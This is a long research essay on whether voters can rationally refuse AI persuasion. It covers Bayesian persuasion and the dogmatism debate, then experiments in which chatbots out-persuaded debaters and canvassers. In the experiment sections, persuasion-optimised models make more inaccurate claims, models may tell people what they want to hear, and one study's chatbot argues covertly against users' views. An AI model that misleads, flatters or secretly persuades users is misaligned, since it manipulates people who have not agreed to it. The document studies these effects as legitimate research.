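*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader who must tell the whole truth may not be worth hearing, even for a listener who reasons perfectly.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and initially thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

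An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions points to guilt more often. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so a defendant it points to has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty. At 50%, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge then convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

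The investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge rightly convicts 30 people and rightly acquits 40, which is also 70. The judge would lose nothing by refusing to hear the evidence, and if hearing it took any time, refusing would be slightly better.

In the school roof example, the equivalent persuader would convince the voter of every true claim and two-thirds of the false ones. The voter would then vote yes 80% of the time and be no better off than if they had always voted no. The persuader who succeeds with 90% of false claims can benefit only from voters who don't know its record, because a voter who knew that figure would never vote yes.

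Two of the model's assumptions protect the judge but may not hold for a campaign's chatbot, since a campaign does not have to explain how it picked its evidence and can leave out unfavorable results. The judge could also do better by demanding stronger evidence. If the prosecutor knew that this judge would convict only at 90% certainty, the prosecutor's best investigation would point to guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones. The judge would then be right about 97 times in 100, but would have to stick to the rule and acquit even when the evidence made guilt 60% likely. A listener known to reject weak evidence may likewise be offered better evidence.

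A voter may find it hard to counter a persuasive case by putting the same facts together for the other side. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers one reason. It models persuasion as choosing, from a stock of true facts, a selection that raises someone's belief above some level. Checking that a given selection works is easy, but no known method always finds one quickly, because each added fact can change what the others suggest. Even 20 facts about a school budget allow more than a million selections. This result concerns the worst case, and much cherry-picking is easy. Still, it helps explain how a listener with access to every relevant fact can be vulnerable to someone with more capacity to search through them.

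### Arguments that seem unanswerable

In practice, the voter doesn't know a persuader's success rates, only that an argument seems convincing. Scott Alexander considers how far to trust that impression in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. It begins with a friend's complaint that too few people will accept a conclusion when given a valid argument for it.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He later read other cranks and found several nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient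 history and now sides with the professors. If someone insists on telling him a new theory, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

Alexander calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and says it is the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true. In the roof example, a persuader who succeeded 90% of the time whether the claim was true or false would leave the voter at 40%. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people should be warier than he is, because almost any smooth talker could argue them into anything. An AI system that argues better than experts could put nearly everyone in the position he was in with Velikovsky, and on many more subjects.

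Readers discussing the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Epistemic learned helplessness*, added a reason to expect this trouble. Most people who believe in plate tectonics have never looked up the evidence for it, while someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking probably has, if only to attack it, so the believer may well lose the debate despite being right. Another reader pointed out that people known to be persuadable tend to attract unsavoury characters. Good's theorem doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that deciding to listen affects nothing else that matters to the outcome.

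Alexander's policy comes from distrusting his own judgement. The philosopher Saul Kripke found that confidence seems to lead to the same place. In a 1972 lecture, published in 2011, he set out what philosophers now call the dogmatism paradox. In simplified form it runs:

1. Someone knows that a claim is true.
2. If the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
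3. So the person can work out that any evidence against the claim is misleading.
4. Above all else, the person wants to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. Therefore they should resolve now not to let any future evidence against the claim influence them.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion seems to recommend a closed mind about everything one knows. Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. After hearing it, the person may no longer know the claim, and so may no longer be entitled to call the evidence misleading. Kripke replied that he was talking about a resolution made in advance, while the person still has the knowledge. Someone who switches off persuasion by AI would also do so in advance. Kripke later added that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational.

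*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) accepts the conclusion, at least for people whose overriding aim is to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones. Part of its defence is that people sometimes should do things without being aware that they should. An ill woman should drink from the cup in front of her if it contains a cure, even if she doesn't know what is in it. In the same sense, someone who knows a claim should ignore evidence against it, whether or not they can tell that they know it. This makes the conclusion less strange, but it also makes the advice hard to follow.

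Jeremy Fantl goes furthest in applying this to real controversies, including vaccines, global warming and who shot President Kennedy. In Fantl (2024), *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a summary of a 2018 book, the argument has three steps:

1. People can know that a controversial claim is true even when they face a counterargument in which every step seems compelling and they can find no flaw.
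2. If people know something, they should do whatever it gives them a decisive reason to do.
3. That an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change one's confidence.

Fantl argues that people should sometimes be closed-minded towards an argument, meaning unwilling to lower their confidence even if they can't find anything wrong with it. Fantl's reason is that clever arguments for false conclusions are common, so an amateur should expect to meet some that seem flawless. Meeting one is then weak evidence that its conclusion is true. For example, most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they are right to go on believing in motion.

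Fantl also thinks people should often not engage with such arguments even closed-mindedly. Someone who admits that nothing will change their mind is unlikely to accomplish much with the other person, and someone who hides it is being deceptive. The objection about deception mostly concerns how people treat one another, so it has little force when the other party is a chatbot. A voter who was sure that a chatbot would not change their mind could argue with it out of curiosity.

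### The same reasoning in the hands of a crank

Someone who thinks the Earth is flat can use all of this reasoning. They can say that they know better, that physicists are good at making false things sound true, and that an amateur should expect to meet arguments they can't answer.

Fantl replies that the principle applies only to people who know, and the flat-earther doesn't. Similarly, it is safe to serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, and this rule is true even though a cook who wrongly thinks a dish contains none could kill a guest. The reply is correct but incomplete, because the flat-earther feels just as sure as anyone else. Fantl accepts that this makes the book an incomplete guide, and leaves the question of when people know things to the rest of epistemology.

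Fantl admits that someone who heard many historians testify that Washington was not the first US President would stop knowing that he was. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* also objects that his principle then seems to advise changing the channel before the historians come on. The reviewer calls this strategy of getting knowledge and then hiding "ostrich epistemology".

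The reviewer's other objection is that if amateurs are easily taken in by bad arguments on a subject, they may have been taken in by whatever convinced them in the first place. Suppose an amateur and an expert both know something, then meet a counterargument that neither can find a flaw in. The expert should be more surprised and so may lose the knowledge, while the amateur apparently keeps it, which seems absurd. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, also questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to dismiss a counterargument and still know.

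Fantl answers that amateurs can have very strong support for a belief without being able to assess every argument about it, as most people do for the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun. They can presume that an expert would find the flaw in an opposing argument, although they may lose their knowledge if they learn that the experts couldn't. The reviewer thinks the amateurs' justification here depends entirely on the experts. For example, a non-logician can dismiss a clever attack on the laws of logic because most logicians have seen it and remain unconvinced.

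The reviewer's explanation seems better, and it makes the flat-earther's position harder to defend, because the flat-earther has to dismiss the experts as well as the argument. It is also close to what Alexander did when he sided with the professors. But it helps only where experts have considered the argument, and an AI system can produce a new argument about a particular school district's roof that no expert has seen.

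The arithmetic of the roof example also limits what a crank can gain by refusing. A voter who refuses to hear a case stays at 40% and gets no reason to become more confident that the claim is false. The calculation also supports ignoring a persuader who succeeds with 90% of false claims, but counts against ignoring one who succeeds with 2%. To justify ignoring everybody, a crank has to assume that everybody is as persuasive with false claims as the first persuader. Many cranks do assume this, and a right to refuse would protect them too.

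Alexander accepts a drawback of this sort. He thinks that people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. One LessWrong reader complained that his policy lets people avoid learning to tell good arguments from bad. Another replied that most people should not trust themselves to do this on most subjects.

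### What the listener would need to know

To decide whether to listen, the voter would need to know how often the system convinces people like them of false claims, compared with true ones. They can't learn this from the conversation, since a convincing case feels the same whether the claim is true or false. Someone would have to test the system on claims already known to be true or false, and the results might differ between school budgets and medicine. Even if research showed that AI persuasion favours the truth on average, that wouldn't establish that a particular system working for a particular client does.

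A rough idea of how often the persuader succeeds with false claims would often be enough. Suppose the voter knows that the persuader is strong but not whether it succeeds with 2% or 90% of false claims. Acting on its convincing arguments gains 0.384 if the rate is 2% and loses 0.144 if it is 90%. This is worthwhile on average only if a 2% rate has more than about a 27% chance of being the true one. Below that, the voter loses nothing by refusing to listen.

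Knowing who is behind the system would help them estimate that chance. If the campaign would have told it to argue for the measure whatever the surveyor's report said, the fact that it does so is no evidence for the measure. The voter could then judge only the content of the case, and would want to know what the campaign left out. If the operator lets the system argue only for claims that have passed an independent check, a convincing case is much stronger evidence.

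The voter also needs to know how well they discount the arguments of a persuader they have reason to distrust. Most people have little evidence about this, particularly with one more persuasive than any they have met.

People already make judgements like these informally. Dutilh Novaes's *Can arguments change minds?* describes argument as a three-stage exchange. A source gets a person's attention, the person decides whether the source is worth engaging with, and only then does the person consider the argument itself. Trust has much of its effect at the second stage, so declining to hear an untrusted source is a normal part of how people handle arguments.

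An AI assistant may pass that second stage because the voter has found it accurate on matters the voter can check. This is the kind of trust Barnes worried about. Although that record is good evidence of how accurate the assistant is when nobody is using it to win votes, it is poor evidence of how often the assistant would convince the voter of something false if somebody were using it that way.

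## Experiments on how persuasive AI is in conversation

Researchers can measure how persuasive an AI is, at least on average, even though the voter can't tell during a conversation. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments like the hypothetical one about the school measure.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* contains the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders so far. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations, some with AI systems and some with humans. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, they rated one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group talked to an AI system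 about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to rely on information. The first experiment compared them with ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters from the world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems still changed opinions by 6.0 points more than the debaters. Over the first two experiments, AI changed opinions by 13.9 points on average, which suggests about 8 for the debaters.

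The average doesn't seem to hide any exceptionally persuasive people. The debaters were all about equally persuasive, and no individual human of any kind was more persuasive than the AI systems' average.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The researchers also made some of the AI systems wait about as long as a debater before replying and write messages of about the same length. These systems tied with the coached debaters.

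| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The restrictions removed most of the differences between the AI and its opponents. But the researchers limited length and speed together, so the tie doesn't show which matters more.

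The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They had a week to prepare and earned £140 an hour. They changed opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI systems changed them by 5.9 points more. This may understate what canvassers can do, since they couldn't use their voices or faces. To keep AI-written text out of their messages, the software also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste in good prepared paragraphs might well have been faster.

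The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and about 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

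Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the researchers overstate this result, because people may treat fractions of a pound differently from real donations. The firm's history suggests the difference is large. It had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, presumably from their own money rather than from a pound given to them by a researcher.

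*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) gives further evidence that AI can change behaviour. AI systems tried to get people to sign one of eight real British petitions and had sizeable effects. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that got people to act, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. So a system that is very good at changing the voter's opinion of the school measure might be only fairly good at getting them to post the ballot.

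In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people from those experiments who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also offered people from the fourth experiment another £1, and the earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A conversation ten months before a vote would thus matter much less than one on the evening before, and the effect would be largest for a voter who asks an assistant for help while filling in a ballot.

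### Why the AI systems won

The most likely explanation is that AI can supply more information than a person can in the same conversation. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

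The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by only about half as much. They also found the slowed AI more human, although it was less persuasive. Human persuaders did no better when they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening.

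These results don't prove that adding claims increases persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the speed limit but not the number of claims. They also can't say why adding claims would work. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it.

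It matters morally why a long list of claims persuades a voter. If the list works because it contains the fact about the school roof that the voter most needed, this looks like rational persuasion. But if it works because 37 claims are too many to examine in 15 minutes, it relies on a mental shortcut, which is part of how El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation. The AI's behaviour in the experiments is the same under both explanations, so a rule against manipulation would be hard to apply to it.

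Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. These results are discouraging for a listener who hopes to discount a strong persuader correctly. But that listener would need to know how often the persuader succeeds when arguing for true conclusions and for false ones. The results don't measure this, because a persuader can use false claims to support a true conclusion and true claims to support a false one.

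### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Before leading the experiments with debaters, Kobi Hackenburg led a much larger study of AI systems alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The results bear on which kinds of refusal would make much difference.

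Refusing conversation would remove only part of the effect. Some participants read a 200-word message by an AI model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5, but the messages alone still had an effect of about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of what conversation achieved. A voter who refused to chat with a campaign's AI but read the leaflet it wrote would still be exposed to most of its influence. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in two American studies. The results might differ because of the models, the issues or the number of participants.

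Refusing profiling would reduce the AI's persuasiveness even less. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. They trained others on data that also included nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and at most 1 point with any method. This measures the benefit of having information about a person beforehand. Every model could still respond to what the person typed, so the result doesn't show that adapting to the listener is useless.

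Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But size was a poor guide to persuasiveness among commercial models, because companies train their models further in different ways after the initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

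The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, using 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. A model as small as that Llama can run on a laptop, so a right that only the largest AI companies had to respect would not cover some models that are nearly as persuasive.

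The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as it could produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two methods that political scientists have developed for human persuaders did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Moral reframing puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on a long and sympathetic exchange of experiences. As in the later experiments, the instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to make them more persuasive, with each additional claim corresponding to about 0.3 points.

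A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the later experiments, 14% of AI's effect remained after a longer wait. The experiments involved different models and people, but together they suggest that the effect of a single conversation fades over several months without disappearing.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims from their conversations. The system, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer of two GPT-4o versions was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The newer version was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims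 was about 13 percentage points lower.

They also estimated the effect of combining every feature that made a model more persuasive. It would be 15.9 points overall, and 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Such a system would make about 22 claims in a conversation, and six or seven of them (about 30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested.

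The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that David Rand, a senior member of the research team, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones.

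If that is right, an honest system could be nearly as persuasive as a careless one on any subject with enough true facts to choose from. A rule against false claims would then do little for a voter who does not want to hear any argument at all.

### Voters in three countries

People may be harder to persuade about a candidate they have watched for years than about a policy. Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this during election campaigns, in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. Their chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and for the leading candidates in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

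In the United States, 2,306 people took part about two months before the election. The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of advertisements that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

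The closest case to the voter's school measure was a Massachusetts ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that the effects there also reached double digits. Most people have probably heard fewer arguments about a ballot initiative than about Donald Trump, and presumably fewer still about borrowing by a local school district. A voter may therefore be easier to persuade on the kind of question they would ask an assistant about.

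Facts again mattered more than other tactics. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Although all the chatbots were told to be accurate, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning candidates in all three countries. About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month.

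### Why older studies found no difference

Until recently, studies usually found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found an advantage for AI of only 0.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be half a point. The range of uncertainty would run from about 1 point in favour of humans to 2 points in favour of AI, so a 6-point gap would lie well outside it.

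Part of the explanation is the age of the AI systems tested. Hölbling and colleagues stopped looking for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were years behind the systems that beat the debaters. An even older analysis, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, combined 121 experiments and found that AI and humans were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. It covered technology such as AI newscasts, much of which had little in common with current chatbots.

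The format probably matters more. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single short text, under 200 words in five cases and under 500 in the other two. A person with a few hours can write 200 good words. AI's advantage in the later experiments came from producing a lot of relevant material within seconds of an objection, which it can't do in a single short text. If so, the older comparisons resembled the condition in which researchers slowed the AI down, which would explain why they also ended in roughly a tie.

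The format can't explain everything, though. Almost half of the participants in the pooled analysis came from two comparisons that included conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fairly capable model, and the overall result was still close to zero. Format made no significant difference when Hölbling and colleagues analysed it alone. It did when they analysed it together with the model and the subject, but they warn that 12 results are too few for such a complicated analysis. The pooled studies also differed in what they told the AI to do, who the human persuaders were and how they measured success. Their results varied so much that the average is a poor estimate of any single study's result.

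So the two bodies of evidence do not really contradict each other. AI had no general advantage over people in writing a persuasive paragraph when these studies took place, but the best recent systems have a substantial advantage in a sustained conversation when instructed to use as many facts as they can.

### Arguing back less

People may also treat an AI system differently from a human opponent. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with an AI model that argued against their initial view. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

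When Tomaino and a co-researcher asked people about this, many said there was little point in trying to change an AI's mind, because it couldn't really hold an opinion or because its makers had fixed its position in advance. This is close to the moral argument that people do not owe a hearing to a persuader with nothing to lose. But people who see no point in arguing with an AI may keep listening to it and just stop producing the objections that would have protected their opinion.

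This can't easily explain why AI was more persuasive than the debaters, since participants did not know whether their partner was an AI, though some may have guessed. It suggests that the gap could be wider in ordinary use, when people know they are talking to an AI. If so, telling people that they are talking to an AI would be a poor substitute for letting them refuse.

The content of the arguments still accounts for most of the persuasion in at least some cases. Waldron describes another experiment by Rand and Pennycook's group, in which an AI's arguments reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories even when those people thought the arguments came from a human expert. People also have less reason to defend their views on exercise than their views on politics, and a committed opponent of school borrowing might dispute any argument for it.

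### When nobody asks the model to persuade

All of these systems had instructions to persuade people. Most people who discuss politics with an assistant have not asked it to persuade them, and if it influences them anyway, that may be good for them.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, as a standard for judging such influence. The organisers of a poll survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. They then survey the same people again. The changes in opinion give some idea of what the public would think if it had time to consider a question properly, and people can accept the method without agreeing in advance on the right answer.

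Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 Americans discuss them with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models had instructions to act as discussion partners and not to argue for a side. Participants' opinions moved less than in experiments where the AI tries to persuade, but 44% said the conversation had changed their views. On the whole, support for the proposals moved in the same direction after conversations with the models as it had in the deliberative polls. A control group that talked to the models about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had much the same influence, even though participants liked some of them considerably more than others.

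Refusing this kind of influence would have a drawback. A voter who avoided discussing the school measure with an assistant might miss a change of mind that a weekend discussing it with neighbours and experts would also have produced, and few people are invited to such a weekend.

The resemblance is only partial. The deliberative polls brought people's opinions closer together, and in particular narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the conversations with AI did neither. If anything, opinions spread out slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more often than a stranger from the other party would. They also stress that a model might move opinions in the same direction as deliberation but by quite different means. A chatbot is also an odd adviser on the subject of chatbots,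 which 34 of the 65 proposals were about.

What people would lose by refusing also depends on what the refusal covers. Nobody had told these models to change anyone's mind, so most of what they did was not persuasion. A voter could decline to hear a case for the measure and still ask what the arguments on each side were. The loss would come from a broader refusal, or from a company that found it too hard to separate persuasion from information and stopped its assistant from discussing ballot measures.

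### Paid to listen

Participants in the experiments with debaters had signed up to take part, earned about £12 an hour, and had to stay for at least two turns of the conversation. In the 2025 experiments with 19 models, people could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes. Most of those who discussed policy for *DeliberationBench* said they enjoyed it. These results show that people in paid studies are often happy to talk with an AI, but they don't show how many would start such a conversation in everyday life, when they could ignore the AI and hear from its opponents too.

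Random assignment makes the two groups similar to each other, but not to the people who never signed up. AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part.

A right to decline persuasion would mainly be for people who do not agree to let an AI try to persuade them. They might be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, because they distrust AI or have already made up their minds. They might also be easier to persuade, since people who know they tend to give in to fluent arguments have a good reason to avoid them. The experiments can't show which is true, and it would be difficult to design one that could. Researchers need people's consent before trying to change their minds, and anyone who gives it, even reluctantly and for a higher fee, is no longer an unwilling listener.

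## What happens when people are free to ignore AI persuasion

Researchers can't recruit people who refuse to take part, but they can give people a chatbot for everyday use and let them talk about whatever they like. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 3,160 participants.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

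The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

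Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the stealth effect would be less than 1 point and the overt effect 9 points. The overt effect is roughly in line with other experiments on overt persuasion.

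Kalla concludes that most experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to overt persuasion, which a chatbot in everyday life can't force on anyone. The experiment is better evidence about everyday life than the paid conversations, since participants could go eight weeks without mentioning the policy.

The average could be this small because the policy rarely came up. If it came up with one participant in ten, and the chatbot moved each of those people by 0.36, the average across the whole group would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. Or the policy may have come up often, but the hidden arguments were weak. The most persuasive AI systems in other experiments made dozens of checkable claims, and a chatbot can't do that with someone who asked about their tax return without revealing that it is trying to persuade them.

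This matters to the voter with the postal ballot, who has already raised the school measure by asking what it would do. If stealth persuasion fails mainly because the subject rarely comes up, that voter is one of the few people it would reach, but the voter has little to fear if it fails because hidden arguments are weak.

The overt conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. But even if that effect faded as much in a month as GPT-4o's did for Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall only from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is still four times the stealth effect. The stealth effect may also be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which makes a shift of 0.034 hard to tell from zero, although adjusting for people's initial opinions helps.

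The experiment covered only one policy and one chatbot. People may have firmer views on economic policy than on a school roof. Barnes worried about trust that grows over years, while participants used an unfamiliar chatbot for only eight weeks. Even so, the result makes it less likely that hidden arguments in an everyday chatbot would swing public opinion.

A shift of 1 percentage point could still decide a very close vote. In the invented vote, the school measure lost by 515 to 485. If the chatbot had won over 1% of the measure's opponents, the measure would have gained about five votes and still lost by 510 to 490. The chatbot would have changed the result only if the margin had been around ten votes or fewer.

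Kalla's conclusion is about the risk to democracies. A person who doesn't want an AI to argue with them may care more about the 21-point average shift among people who had the overt conversation, which gives some idea of how much the freedom to avoid one matters. But not everyone has that freedom. For example, an employee whose company makes them discuss their pension with an AI adviser can't avoid overt persuasion by changing the subject.

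### What it costs to get someone to listen

Few people seem to want a political conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many do. They use the political scientist John Zaller's idea that, to be persuaded, a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers have already paid people for their attention.

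Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos arguing for the same policies, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a three-minute video by a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks.

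To study the first step, the researchers bought advertisements from Meta that invited people to chat with an AI. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. They then ran an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 typed at least one message and 73, fewer than one in a hundred, typed at least two.

The other 8,000 or so people ignored an invitation, which is easy and normal to do. Most people scroll past most advertisements, and a dollar from a stranger may look like a scam. Some of the 8,000 might have enjoyed the conversation, so they shouldn't be counted as people who refused AI persuasion, or as evidence that people want protection from it.

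Chen and colleagues used these results to estimate the cost of changing one vote. They assumed that each chatbot conversation would have the lasting effect of 5 percentage points found in the first experiment, or one vote for every 20 conversations. They also assumed that an unskippable YouTube advertisement would have only 1% of the effect that video had in the experiment, or one vote for every 2,000 viewings.

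| How the campaign reaches people | Cost of one conversation or viewing | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the research website Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Unskippable video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

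The chatbot looks cheaper largely because of assumptions about how much of each effect would survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's experimental effect would survive, and the median answer was 14%. They used 1%, the lowest answer anyone gave, because campaign advertising usually does very little and experts tend to be overconfident about it. At 14%, a vote won by video would cost about $7. They assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. If it also kept only 14%, a vote won through the advertisement offering $1 would cost about $377.

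They acknowledge that their estimate may be too favorable to the chatbot, and that people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than people recruited through Meta did. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* adds that participants knew they were talking to an AI as part of a scientific study, and may have considered it more neutral than they would a campaign's chatbot. The comparison therefore can't show that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

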